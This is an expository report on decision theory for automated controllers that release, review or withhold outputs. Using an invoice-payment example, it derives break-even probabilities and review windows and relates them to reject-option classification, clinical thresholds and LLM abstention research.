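# Release, review or abstain: how an automated controller should choose when a wrong release is very costly

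## What is the controller choosing between, and what does it need to know?

An automated controller is a program or policy that decides what happens to another system's output, such as a payment, a change to a piece of software, or an answer to a customer. It can *release* the output, letting it take effect without further checks. It can send the output to *review*, which means paying for a human check, after which the reviewer delivers, blocks or repairs it. Or it can *abstain*, withholding the output without any check. The choice is hard because the controller doesn't know whether the output is right. The loss from releasing a wrong output is also often much larger than the small gain from releasing a right one, and can be a hundred times as large or more.

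Suppose a company's accounts program has read a $1,000 invoice and prepared a bank transfer. If the invoice is genuine, paying it today earns a 1% prompt-payment discount, or $10. If a fraudster sent it, paying it loses the company the whole $1,000. Releasing the transfer means the bank sends the money now. Review means a clerk compares the account number with the supplier's records, at a cost of about $2 in working time, and then approves or stops the transfer. If the controller abstains, no money leaves the bank. A genuine supplier will ask again and get the full price later, so the company loses only the $10 discount.

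Several fields studied this problem before language models had controllers. By 1955 meteorologists had described the cost-loss problem, in which someone who reads a weather forecast either pays for protection or risks a larger loss. In 1957 C. K. Chow studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques, and gave them the option to reject a character when the signal was ambiguous. In 1970 he wrote that rejects went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection" (both papers are reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow's reject option did not separate review from abstaining, but later work in medicine did. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, and in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) they added a test, so that the doctor could withhold treatment,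 test first, or treat at once. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, trace today's controllers for language models back to Chow's reject option. Their controller chooses, for each question, whether to answer directly, look up evidence, pass the question to a stronger model, or abstain.

### States, outcomes and expected utility

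Decision theory describes all these problems in the same terms. The *state* is the relevant fact that the controller does not know, which here is whether the output is right. Releasing or withholding the output does not change whether it is right, because the output already exists. An *action* is one of the controller's three options, which are to release the output, send it for review or abstain. An *outcome* is the result of an action in a given state, such as money going to a fraudster.

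Here p is the probability that the output is right, given the controller's evidence. The invoice is either genuine or not, but p depends on what the controller knows, so another controller with access to the supplier's records could reasonably assign a different p to the same transfer.

A *utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. It can be a sum of money when the sums are small for whoever bears them, but a leaked medical record has no obvious price, and a loss that would bankrupt the company is worse than its size in dollars suggests. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Decision Theory*, a handbook entry, gives the rule of preferring the action with the higher expected utility. The rule is advice about how to choose, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories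 of Rational Choice* distinguishes from classical economics' frequent use of the same mathematics to describe how people do choose. Reviewers and language models may well depart from the rule, but that is not an objection to it as advice.

Sorting outputs into right and wrong is a simplification, because wrong outputs do different amounts of harm. Chow's 1957 paper, in Agrawala's collection, allowed for this by weighting each kind of misreading separately, since reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine. If the controller considers only two states, right and wrong, the loss from a wrong release has to be an average over all the ways an output can be wrong.

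The expected loss from a release will be wrong if the same events are counted in both the probabilities and the utilities. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that Pauker and Kassirer's model assumes the two are independent. If doctors define a disease by the events that the treatment should prevent, those events enter the calculation twice. For a payments example, suppose that 5% of transfers are wrong, and that a wrong one costs 100 units unless the bank recovers it, which it does half the time. The average loss per wrong transfer is then 50 units, and the expected loss from releasing one transfer is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. A designer who also counts the recovered transfers as "right" will get 0.025 × 50 = 1.25, half the correct figure. Defining "wrong" by what the output is (a payment that the company does not owe) prevents this error, because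 what happens afterwards then affects only the utilities.

### Why abstaining can count as zero

The controller never needs to know how good an outcome is in itself. It needs to know how much better or worse one action is than another. Write u(release, right) for the utility of releasing an output that is right, and so on for the other combinations. The advantage of releasing over abstaining is then

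p × [u(release, right) − u(abstain, right)] + (1 − p) × [u(release, wrong) − u(abstain, wrong)].

The utilities appear only as the two differences in square brackets. The first is G, the gain from delivering a right output, and the second is −L, where L is the loss from delivering a wrong one. Both are measured relative to abstaining, so abstaining has utility 0. This works even if abstaining has different consequences in the two states. In the invoice example, withholding a genuine payment forgoes a discount, while withholding a fraudulent one avoids a loss, and that avoided loss is L. The subtraction is valid because p is the same whichever action the controller takes.

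Pauker and Kassirer built their model this way. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' account of it, the benefit of treatment is the difference treating makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm is the difference it makes to a patient who does not. The weather problem can be put in the same form, although its payoffs are measured from a different zero. In the payoff table from CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, protecting costs the same whether or not bad weather comes, while going unprotected costs nothing in good weather and a larger sum in bad. Suppose protection costs 1 and an unprotected grower loses 101 in a frost. Compared with protecting, going unprotected gains 1 on a mild night and loses 100 on a frosty one, which are the same stakes as the invoice's in units of $10.

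The units do not matter either. Multiplying every utility by ten turns 1 and 100 into $10 and $1,000 without changing the order of the actions. The utilities affect the choice only through the ratio of loss to gain and, when review is an option, the ratio of its cost to the gain. *Predictability and economic value* makes the same point about weather forecasts. For a given event and forecast system, the only thing about a user that affects a forecast's value to them is their ratio of cost to loss. Chow's 1970 paper set the cost of a correct reading to 0 and the cost of an error to 1, which left only the relative cost of a reject to choose.

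The differences can still be set wrongly. Jiang and colleagues note that if a controller's loss counts only accuracy, abstaining incurs the same loss as a wrong answer, which means L = 0 in the notation used here. Such a controller never has a reason to abstain, however unsure it is, because a guess might be right.

### What each action can lead to

To evaluate review, the controller needs three more quantities. The cost of review, c, is in the same units as G and L and applies whatever the reviewer decides. The *detection rate* d is the probability that the reviewer stops a wrong output. The *false-block rate* f is the probability that the reviewer stops a correct output. A perfect reviewer would have d = 1 and f = 0. The payoffs are as follows.

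| Action | If the output is right (probability p) | If the output is wrong (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | G | −L |
| Review | G − c if delivered (probability 1 − f); −c if blocked (probability f) | −c if blocked (probability d); −L − c if delivered (probability 1 − d) |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out repair. In it, an output that the reviewer stops is worth the same as one that the controller withholds, apart from the fee. A reviewer who corrects the account number and then sends the payment adds more value than one who only blocks it, so including repair would make review worth more. The table also treats d and f as the same for every output, regardless of the controller's confidence in it, though real reviewers may be less consistent.

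Weighting each entry by its probability gives the three expected utilities:

- Release: pG − (1 − p)L
- Review: p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c
- Abstain: 0

The reviewer lets through a fraction 1 − f of the gains and a fraction 1 − d of the losses, so the formula for review is the one for release with each term scaled by its fraction and the reviewer's charge, c, subtracted. Review is attractive when it removes much more of the loss than of the gain.

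For the running example, take one unit to be $10, the value of a single correct payment. Then G = 1, L = 100 and c = 0.2. Let the clerk catch nine wrong transfers in ten, so that d = 0.9, and stop one right transfer in twenty by mistake, so that f = 0.05. These are round figures for illustration, and no survey of accounts departments lies behind them. If the controller puts the probability that the transfer is right at p = 0.95, the results are

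- Release: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05
- Review: 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.2 = 0.2025, or about 0.20
- Abstain: 0

For a payment that is 95% likely to be right, review is the best choice by a small margin and release is by far the worst. Among 2,000 such transfers, we would expect 1,900 to be right and 100 to be wrong. Releasing them all would gain 1,900 units and lose 10,000. If a clerk reviews them all, the clerk releases 1,805 of the right transfers and stops 95, and stops 90 of the wrong ones and releases 10. The company then gains 1,805 units, loses 1,000 and pays 400 for the clerk's time, which leaves it 405 units ahead, or 0.2025 per transfer.

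These averages don't show how different the actions are. The *outcome set* of an action is the list of results it can lead to, and the three actions' sets have no values in common. Release can lead to a gain of 1 or a loss of 100. Abstaining always leads to 0. Review can lead to a gain of 0.8 (a right payment delivered, less the fee), a loss of 0.2 (a payment blocked, whether right or wrong), or a loss of 100.2 (a wrong payment that the clerk approved).

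Review cuts the chance of the large loss from 1 in 20 under release to 1 in 200, but only abstaining removes it. The loss is also slightly bigger under review, because the company has paid the clerk as well. In the example, review beats abstaining by a fifth of a unit on average but carries a 1-in-200 chance of losing about 100 units. This seems a fair trade for a company that handles thousands of invoices, but it is much less obviously fair if the large loss is one that nobody could absorb even once.

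### A probability, and not just a verdict

G and L depend on the stakes, and c, d and f depend on the reviewers, so a designer can estimate these five numbers in advance for a whole class of outputs. The controller needs a new estimate of the sixth number, p, for each output, and that estimate must be more precise than "probably right". With the other numbers unchanged, release has a higher expected utility than review at p = 0.999, about 0.90 against 0.74. At p = 0.6, both have negative expected utility, and the controller should abstain. An estimator that reported only whether an output was more likely right than wrong would give the same answer at p = 0.6, 0.95 and 0.999, even though the best actions are abstain, review and release, respectively.

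Estimation methods that give the same verdict can give quite different probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two numerical reports on the same yes-or-no question. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, simple averaging gives 0.55. A formula for two independent events, either of which would make the answer yes, gives 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.5, both results count as yes, so testing accuracy at that cut-off cannot distinguish the formulas, even though the chance of error is 45% by the first formula and 14% by the second.

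The probability estimates must also be *calibrated*, which means they match how often the outputs are right, so about 95 in 100 of the outputs given 95% should be right. In the running example, if only 90 in 100 of the transfers marked 95% were right, the expected utility of review would be about −0.35, and the company would do better to abstain.

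## At what probability does release tie with abstaining, and with review?

In the running example, release is the worst of the three actions at p = 0.95 and the best at p = 0.999. As p rises between these values, release becomes better than abstaining and then, at a slightly higher p, better than review. The value of p at which two actions have equal expected utility is their *break-even probability*. The controller should release an output only when p is above the break-even probabilities of release with both abstaining and review.

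### Release against abstaining

Abstaining is worth 0, so release ties with it when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

pG = (1 − p)L, which gives p = L/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 100, release ties with abstaining at a probability of 100/101, or 0.990. One fraudulent invoice costs as much as a hundred discounts bring in, so a batch of 101 transfers breaks even if exactly one is bad. When L is much larger than G, multiplying L by ten adds roughly one more nine to the tie probability, which is 0.909 for L = 10 and 0.999 for L = 1,000.

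In terms of odds, the same equation is p/(1 − p) = L/G. Release beats abstaining when the odds that the output is right are better than 100 to 1. Odds are useful when evidence arrives in pieces because, by Bayes' theorem, each piece multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is for a right output than for a wrong one. A transfer with p = 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. The clerk approves 95% of right transfers and 10% of wrong ones, so approval multiplies the odds by 9.5, to about 180 to 1. That is better than 100 to 1, so the company is right to pay the transfers that the clerk approves.

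An invoice's size doesn't affect this tie, because the discount and the possible loss are both proportional to it, but in other businesses the size of a transaction does matter. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a bank that earns 2% on a legitimate card payment and loses the full amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment also costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a payment of x dollars, G is then 0.02x + 20 and L is x + 20. The bank should approve a $100 payment if it is more than 84.5% likely to be legitimate. The tie rises to 96.2% for a $1,000 payment and 97.9% for a $10,000 payment.

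### Chow's rule and Elkan's threshold

Chow's reject option leads to the same formula on a different scale. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual modern statement of his rule. A correct reading has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of k, which is between 0 and 0.5. The program should reject an item when the probability of its most likely class is 1 − k or less.

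For the invoice, a right payment has a cost of −G, abstaining has a cost of 0 and a wrong payment has a cost of L. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the general expression for Chow's k as the cost of rejecting (here, abstaining) minus the cost of being correct, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of being correct. With the invoice's costs, k is G/(G + L), or 1/101, so 1 − k is L/(G + L). Requiring k to be below 0.5 assumes that a wrong release loses more than a right one gains.

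Chow's rule also applies when there is more than one kind of error. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a version in which the program rejects when the expected loss from predicting is at least the cost of rejecting. So a controller that can tell a probable fraud from a probable typing error should compare expected losses instead of using one average L for both.

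Elkan's paper addresses a related problem, in which a classifier chooses between two labels and the two possible mistakes have different costs. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes the resulting threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If "positive" means that the output is right and should be released, a false positive is a wrong release, which costs L, and a false negative is a right output withheld, which forgoes G. The threshold is again L/(G + L), and Elkan notes that either action is optimal when p equals this threshold.

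Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, using a public dataset of German loan applicants as the example. The dataset's cost table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. The 5 is money lost, whereas the 1 is profit forgone, and Elkan shows that totals computed from the table are wrong. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, because a good loan is still better than refusing by 1 and a bad loan is still worse by 5. The bank should therefore lend when the probability of repayment is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A designer would get the wrong threshold by counting the profit twice, once as a gain from lending and again as a penalty for refusing. That makes G equal to 2 and lowers the threshold to 0.71.

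With a single fixed threshold, the controller only needs to know which side of it p is on, not the value of p. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to follow Chow's rule without estimating probabilities, which they consider unreliable in large neural networks. For a two-class problem, they train two classifiers, with the losses for errors set so that one predicts the positive class when its probability is above 1 − k and the other when it is above k. They reject any case that falls between the two thresholds. Elkan instead recommended training an ordinary classifier and applying the threshold to its probability estimates. This suits a controller better if the stakes differ between outputs, because it can compare one estimate of p with any threshold, while a classifier trained for a loss of 100 is no use when the loss is 1,000.

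### The same threshold as an exam rule

Most tests of language models score only accuracy, so L is 0 and answering ties with abstaining at a probability of 0. Any guess that has a chance of being right therefore scores better, on average, than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating a different scoring rule in the question itself. The examiner chooses a threshold t, and the rule has two versions.

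In the penalty version, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). Setting G = 1 and L = t/(1 − t) in the formula for the tie gives

L/(G + L) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t.

In the credit version a mistake earns 0 and abstaining earns t. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer then gains 1 − t and a mistake loses t. These add up to 1, so the tie is at t again. For t = 0.75, the examiner can either charge 3 points for a mistake or give 0.75 of a point for abstaining. The invoice's stakes correspond to a penalty of 100 or a credit of 0.990. (The 2025 preprint of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. A model that took that number seriously would start answering at 0.67.)

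Subtracting t from every score in the credit version and dividing by 1 − t turns it into the penalty version, so a model should make the same choice on any one question under either. But the two versions weight thresholds differently when scores are averaged over several of them. Under the penalty version, an answer that is certain to be right beats abstaining by 1 point at every t. Under the credit version, it beats abstaining by 0.25 at t = 0.75 and by only 0.01 at t = 0.99, so questions with high thresholds hardly affect the average. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives results on both scales whose interpretation depends on the scale. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, shift the credit version so that abstaining is worth 0. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, a mistake loses t, and the expected score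 of an answer is p − t.

The designer of a controller calculates the threshold from the stakes. An examiner can instead choose a threshold first and set the penalty to match, as Kalai and colleagues do. Their preprint accepts that the threshold may be somewhat arbitrary or even random, because penalties that matched real harms would differ for every application and group of users. Even if a model obeyed a stated threshold perfectly, someone would still have to calculate L/(G + L) for its particular task.

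### Review with a sure value

The credit version also supplies the simplest model of review. Suppose that sending an output to review is worth a fixed amount v, whether the output is right or wrong. Release ties with it when pG − (1 − p)L = v, so

p = (v + L)/(G + L).

When v = 0, this is the probability at which release ties with abstaining. The probability required for release rises with the value of review.

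Several published schemes for training or prompting language models have this form, with a guaranteed reward for declining to answer. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a mistake, so the tie is at (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses 1 and −1 but gives 2t − 1 for abstaining. The tie is then at (2t − 1 + 1)/2 = t, so its trainers can set any threshold by changing only the reward for abstaining.

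The sure value can also be negative. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) compares acting with escalating for a specialist system that handles most tasks well and a few disastrously. Acting brings a small gain or a large loss, while escalating brings the same fixed loss whether acting would have gone well or badly. This model makes sense when somebody has to deal with the task. If the system could abstain without loss, it would never accept a loss to escalate for the same result. Qian identifies the best rule for choosing between acting and escalating as Chow's, and draws from it the design lesson that the threshold is an economic quantity. The threshold has to rise when L rises, so hard-coding it is bad design.

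### A reviewer who can only approve or block

The clerk's review isn't worth a sure amount, because its result depends on the transfer. Start with a perfect clerk (d = 1 and f = 0) who cannot correct anything. Review is worth pG − c, and release is worth pG − (1 − p)L. The right payments go out under both actions, so G cancels, leaving c = (1 − p)L, or

p = 1 − c/L.

In the example, release ties with review at a probability of 1 − 0.2/100 = 0.998. At that probability, one transfer in 500 is wrong. Checking all 500 costs 100 units, the same as the loss from the one wrong transfer.

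For a fallible clerk, subtract the expected utility of review from that of release. The difference is

pfG + c − (1 − p)dL.

By releasing, the company keeps the discounts that the clerk would have blocked by mistake, and saves the fee. In exchange it bears the losses that the clerk would have prevented. Setting the difference to zero gives

p = (dL − c)/(dL + fG),

which is 89.8/90.05, or 0.9972, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.05. In odds the tie is at (dL − c)/(fG + c), about 359 to 1. If dL is less than c, the fee is more than the clerk could save even on an output known to be wrong, and release beats review at every p.

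Suppose the controller has 10,000 transfers exactly at this tie. About 28 of them are wrong, and the clerks would stop 25 of those, saving about 2,500 units. But the clerks would also charge 2,000 units and block about 500 genuine payments, losing a discount of one unit on each.

False alarms affect the tie more than one might expect. The tie would be at 0.9978 for a clerk who missed one fraud in ten but never stopped a genuine payment, and at 0.9975 for a clerk who caught every fraud but stopped one genuine payment in twenty. A missed fraud is a hundred times as costly as a false alarm, but near the tie there are hundreds of genuine payments for each fraudulent one, so the clerk has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a fraud.

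These ties determine only whether release is better than review. At probabilities between 0.9901 and 0.9972, release is better than abstaining, but paying the clerk to review is better than either.

### A reviewer who can repair

Now let a perfect clerk find the supplier's real account number and send the money there. If the output is right, the clerk delivers it, and if it is wrong, the clerk makes it right. Review then always yields G − c, so it has a sure value, and putting v = G − c into the earlier formula gives

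p = (G − c + L)/(G + L) = 1 − c/(G + L).

The denominator is G + L instead of L because this clerk turns a loss of L into a gain of G, while a blocking clerk only turns it into 0. In the running example, this raises the tie only from 0.99800 to 0.99802, because the recovered discount is a hundredth of the loss. The difference is much larger when the gain and loss are equal. With G = 1, L = 1 and c = 0.2, release ties with review at 0.8 if the reviewer blocks wrong outputs and at 0.9 if the reviewer repairs them. For an output with p = 0.85, release is worth 0.70, a blocking review 0.65 and a repairing review 0.80. The controller should therefore send this output to a repairing reviewer but release it if the reviewer can only block, even though both reviewers charge the same fee and make no mistakes.

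Review can also be worse than abstaining. Suppose the clerk's check takes so long that the prompt-payment discount lapses. Approving a genuine payment then gains the company nothing over abstaining, a fraudulent one is still blocked, and the company pays the review fee in both cases. This is Qian's sure price, with v = −c. The probability at which release ties with review falls to (L − c)/(G + L), which is 0.988 for the invoice and 0.4 when G and L are both 1. A designer who knows only the review fee therefore can't tell when to bypass review.

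Repair is worth more for an imperfect clerk than for a perfect one, though mostly for a different reason. If the clerk repairs every wrong transfer that the check catches, but still loses the genuine ones stopped by mistake, the tie is

p = [d(G + L) − c]/[d(G + L) + fG],

or 0.99725, barely above the 0.99722 of the clerk who only blocks. If the clerk also telephones suppliers about the stopped payments, and so rescues the genuine ones in time for the discount, f is effectively 0 and the tie rises to 0.9978. So in a business like this one, with large losses and small gains, a second look at blocked outputs does more for review than the ability to fix bad ones.

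### Two published break-evens

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies language models that either carry out their own decision or escalate the case to a human. A correct decision costs nothing, a wrong one costs c_w, and escalating costs c_l for the human's labour. The paper's first theorem is that a model with calibrated estimates minimises expected cost by escalating whenever its probability of being correct is below 1 − c_l/c_w. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 0.75.

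This has the same form as the blocking clerk's 1 − c/L, but c_w is the difference between a wrong result and a correct one. When the human decides the case, that difference is G + L, and the theorem gives the tie for a perfect repairer. When the human can only block, release and review both deliver the correct outputs, so only the loss L from an error matters. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju can treat the human as perfect because they define the correct answer as the one the human prefers. That is reasonable for film recommendations but not for invoices, because an invoice can be fraudulent even if a clerk approves it.

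Their second theorem concerns a model that uses the right threshold but overstates or understates every probability by the same amount. Expected cost rises with the size of this bias in either direction, but not necessarily at the same rate, and the difference is large when the stakes are high. With the perfect blocking clerk, for example, the threshold is 0.998. A controller that overstates p by 0.01 releases transfers whose true probability is only 0.988, accepting an expected loss of 1.2 units to save a fee of 0.2. A controller that understates p by 0.01 never reaches the threshold, so it reviews everything and wastes at most 0.2 units per transfer.

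Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for reviewers who make mistakes. The setting is close to the running example: a program reads fields such as amounts and account numbers from invoices and bank statements, and people check some of its readings. Lonkar writes r for the probability that a field is still wrong after review. Accepting a field has an expected loss of (1 − p)L and reviewing it has one of c + rL, so review is better when

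p < 1 − r − c/L.

Lonkar, too, measures loss relative to a correct field, so in this report's notation the last term is c/(G + L) if the reviewer supplies the correct value.

Lonkar's condition makes the important assumption that r doesn't vary with p. This assumption fails for a clerk who catches a fixed fraction d of wrong payments, because the fraction of all payments that are wrong and get past the clerk is (1 − p)(1 − d), which shrinks as p rises. With d = 0.9, it is 0.005 at p = 0.95 and 0.0004 at p = 0.996. Substituting (1 − p)(1 − d) for r in the condition, and ignoring false alarms, gives a tie at p = 1 − c/(dL), which matches the formula for the imperfect clerk when f = 0.

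Suppose the company measures r on doubtful transfers, finds 0.005, and uses that figure for all transfers. It will calculate that release ties with review at p = 0.993. If the clerk catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms, the tie is actually at p = 0.9978. At p = 0.996, the company will release a transfer at an expected loss of 0.4 units because it expects review to cost 0.7 units, counting the fee and the remaining errors. Review would actually have cost 0.24 units.

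A fixed r suits reviewers who replace the output with their own work. A clerk who retypes the account number from the paper invoice, without looking at the program's reading, makes typing errors at a rate that doesn't depend on how sure the program was. If the program's reading is 99.9% likely to be right and the clerk mistypes one number in 200, replacing the reading raises the chance of an error from 0.1% to 0.5%. A fixed detection rate suits reviewers who can only approve or block the output they are given. They may block good outputs, but they cannot add wrong ones.

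The choice between these assumptions matters most when L is very large. If the detection rate is fixed, the probability at which release ties with review approaches 1 as L grows, so when L is large enough, almost any doubt justifies a review. If r is fixed instead, that probability never exceeds 1 − r, so an output that is more reliable than the reviewer's own work should bypass that reviewer however large L is.

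Many real reviewers both screen and rewrite. Lonkar's more general model lets the loss after review vary by document. Lonkar also recommends recording separately the machine errors that reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct outputs they change needlessly, and the cases they pass on unresolved. The first two give d and 1 − d, and the third gives f. A model in which every review ends in a decision cannot represent the fourth.

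### How the ties move

The table starts from G = 1, L = 100, c = 0.2, d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and each of the last four columns changes one of these numbers. The bottom row describes a reviewer who replaces the output and errs in one case out of 200. A dash means the tie does not depend on that quantity. Raising L raises every tie. A higher fee, a lower detection rate or more false alarms make review less attractive, so release becomes the better choice at a lower probability. For the imperfect clerk, doubling the fee lowers that probability about as much as cutting the detection rate from 90% to 50%.

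| Release ties with | Formula | Example | L = 1,000 | c = 0.4 | d = 0.5 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | L/(G + L) | 0.9901 | 0.9990 | – | – | – |
| Perfect reviewer who blocks | 1 − c/L | 0.9980 | 0.9998 | 0.9960 | – | – |
| Perfect reviewer who repairs | 1 − c/(G + L) | 0.9980 | 0.9998 | 0.9960 | – | – |
| Imperfect reviewer who blocks | (dL − c)/(dL + fG) | 0.9972 | 0.9997 | 0.9950 | 0.9950 | 0.9967 |
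| Reviewer who replaces the output, r = 0.005 | 1 − r − c/(G + L) | 0.9930 | 0.9948 | 0.9910 | – | – |

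## When is review worth paying for if the controller can simply abstain?

When an output is too doubtful to release, the controller can withhold it for free instead of paying for review. Review is therefore worthwhile only if, after its fee, it is better than both releasing the output and abstaining.

### The review window

Abstaining is worth 0, so review ties with it when the gains that the reviewer lets through equal the fee plus the losses that the reviewer misses:

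p(1 − f)G = (1 − p)(1 − d)L + c, which gives p = [(1 − d)L + c]/[(1 − f)G + (1 − d)L].

In the running example this probability is 10.2/10.95, or 0.9315. Below it the company should withhold the transfer, and above 0.9972, where release ties with review, it should pay without checking. Between the two is the *review window*, the range of p in which review beats both alternatives. Although the window is narrow in p, the share of transfers that are wrong falls from about 1 in 15 at the lower end to 1 in 360 at the upper end.

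Plotted against p, each action's expected utility is a straight line. Release climbs steeply from −100 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. Review climbs from −10.2 to 0.75, and abstaining stays flat at 0. Only the right-hand end of the plot matters here:

| p | Release | Review | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −9.10 | −0.35 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.9315 | −5.92 | 0 | 0 | Review and abstain tie |
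| 0.95 | −4.05 | 0.20 | 0 | Review |
| 0.9901 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | Review |
| 0.9972 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | Release and review tie |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0 | Release |

The lower end of the window depends much more on the frauds the clerk misses than on the fee. If the clerk charged nothing, the lower end would fall only to 0.913. If the clerk charged the usual fee but never made a mistake, it would fall to c/G, or 0.2.

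### A ceiling on the fee

The window can also be empty. While abstaining is the better alternative, review's advantage over it grows with p, because more of the outputs are right. Once release is the better alternative, review's advantage shrinks as p grows, because there are fewer errors to catch. The advantage is therefore greatest at p = L/(G + L), where release ties with abstaining. At that probability pG and (1 − p)L both equal GL/(G + L). The reviewer lets through a fraction 1 − f of the gain and 1 − d of the loss, so review is worth

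GL(d − f)/(G + L) − c.

The window exists only if this is positive, so c must be below GL(d − f)/(G + L). In the example, this ceiling is 85/101, or 0.84 units ($8.42). The clerk's check costs the company $2, so some transfers are worth sending to the clerk, and this would be true at any price below $8.42. At exactly $8.42, all three actions are worth 0 at p = 0.9901, and the window shrinks to that single point. Above $8.42, the company should never use the clerk.

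The ceiling on the review fee depends on the reviewer's accuracy only through d − f. A clerk who stops half of all transfers at random catches half the frauds but also stops half the legitimate transfers, so d − f is 0 and the check isn't worth any fee.

Once the possible loss L is much larger than the gain G, raising it further has little effect on the most that a check can be worth. That ceiling equals G(d − f) multiplied by L/(G + L). As L grows, the fraction approaches 1, so the ceiling approaches G(d − f), which is $8.50 here. If a wrong transfer cost the company $10 million instead of $1,000, while a right one still gained $10, the most the company should pay for a check would rise from $8.42 to $8.50. The company can already avoid the loss for free by withholding the transfer, so review adds only a chance of collecting the $10. Even a reviewer who repaired every wrong output could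 not be worth more than G.

A designer who ignores the option to abstain will overpay for review. At p = 0.95, the clerk's check is worth about $44.50 before the fee if the only alternative is release, but about $4 if the company can also withhold the transfer. If the possible loss is ten times larger, the first figure rises to about $450 and the second falls to zero, because the clerk's misses now cost more than the discounts are worth. The window has moved up to between 0.9926 and 0.9997, which excludes a transfer at 0.95. If the loss is large enough, the window may lie above the probability of any output the company produces, and the controller will then always abstain.

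### Review as a purchase of information

The clerk's check is valuable only if its result could change the company's decision. Without a check, the company would pay transfers with odds better than 100 to 1 and withhold the rest. The clerk's approval multiplies the odds by 9.5, and a block divides them by 18 (the ratio of d to f). The company should therefore withhold any transfer that starts below 10.5 to 1, because even an approval would leave it below 100 to 1, and pay any that starts above 1,800 to 1, because even a block would leave it above 100 to 1. The check has no value in either case. It is worth most at 100 to 1, where paying and withholding would otherwise be equally good.

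A free check would be worth having when the probability that an invoice is genuine is between 0.913 and 0.9994, and the $2 fee narrows this range at both ends. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, make the same point about expensive or harmful medical tests, and expect it to matter mostly for patients who barely qualify for testing. For invoices, the fee matters more at the upper end. It raises the lower limit from odds of 10.5 to 13.6 but cuts the upper limit from 1,800 to 359, because near the upper limit the company pays for hundreds of checks to find one fraud.

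Doctors sometimes order tests and then disregard the results. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) discusses 90 patients in Uganda who started tuberculosis treatment. Fifty had not had a rapid molecular test called Xpert, 18 had tested positive, and 22 had tested negative. The test did not prevent treatment for those 22, although it might have if their doctors had given the result more weight. Decroo and colleagues put the chance of tuberculosis before testing at 17%, and use a calculation from Rwanda that treatment is worthwhile above 12%. On their counts, a negative result lowers the chance to about 7%, which is low enough to change the decision. They estimate that treatment would still be worthwhile after a negative result if the chance before testing were above 28%.

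These calculations assume that d and f are fixed. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), points out that many tests give a score instead of a yes or no, and that the best cut-off depends on the prior probability of disease. A calculation that uses a single cut-off makes the testing window too narrow. It would also make the review window too narrow if the clerk could be stricter with doubtful transfers. Suppose that, for the same fee, a strict check stops 98% of wrong transfers and 30% of right ones. It would lose too many discounts at p = 0.99, but it would beat abstaining at any p above 0.815.

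### An action that is never best in hindsight

Suppose the clerk is perfect and still charges 0.2. If the transfer is right, release yields 1, review 0.8 and abstaining 0. If it is wrong, abstaining yields 0, review −0.2 and release −100. In hindsight, another action would always have been better than review. Yet the company doesn't know in advance whether the transfer is right, and at p = 0.95 review has an expected utility of 0.75, higher than that of release or abstaining.

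Moral philosophers have argued over cases with this structure. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, who can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two would turn out better.

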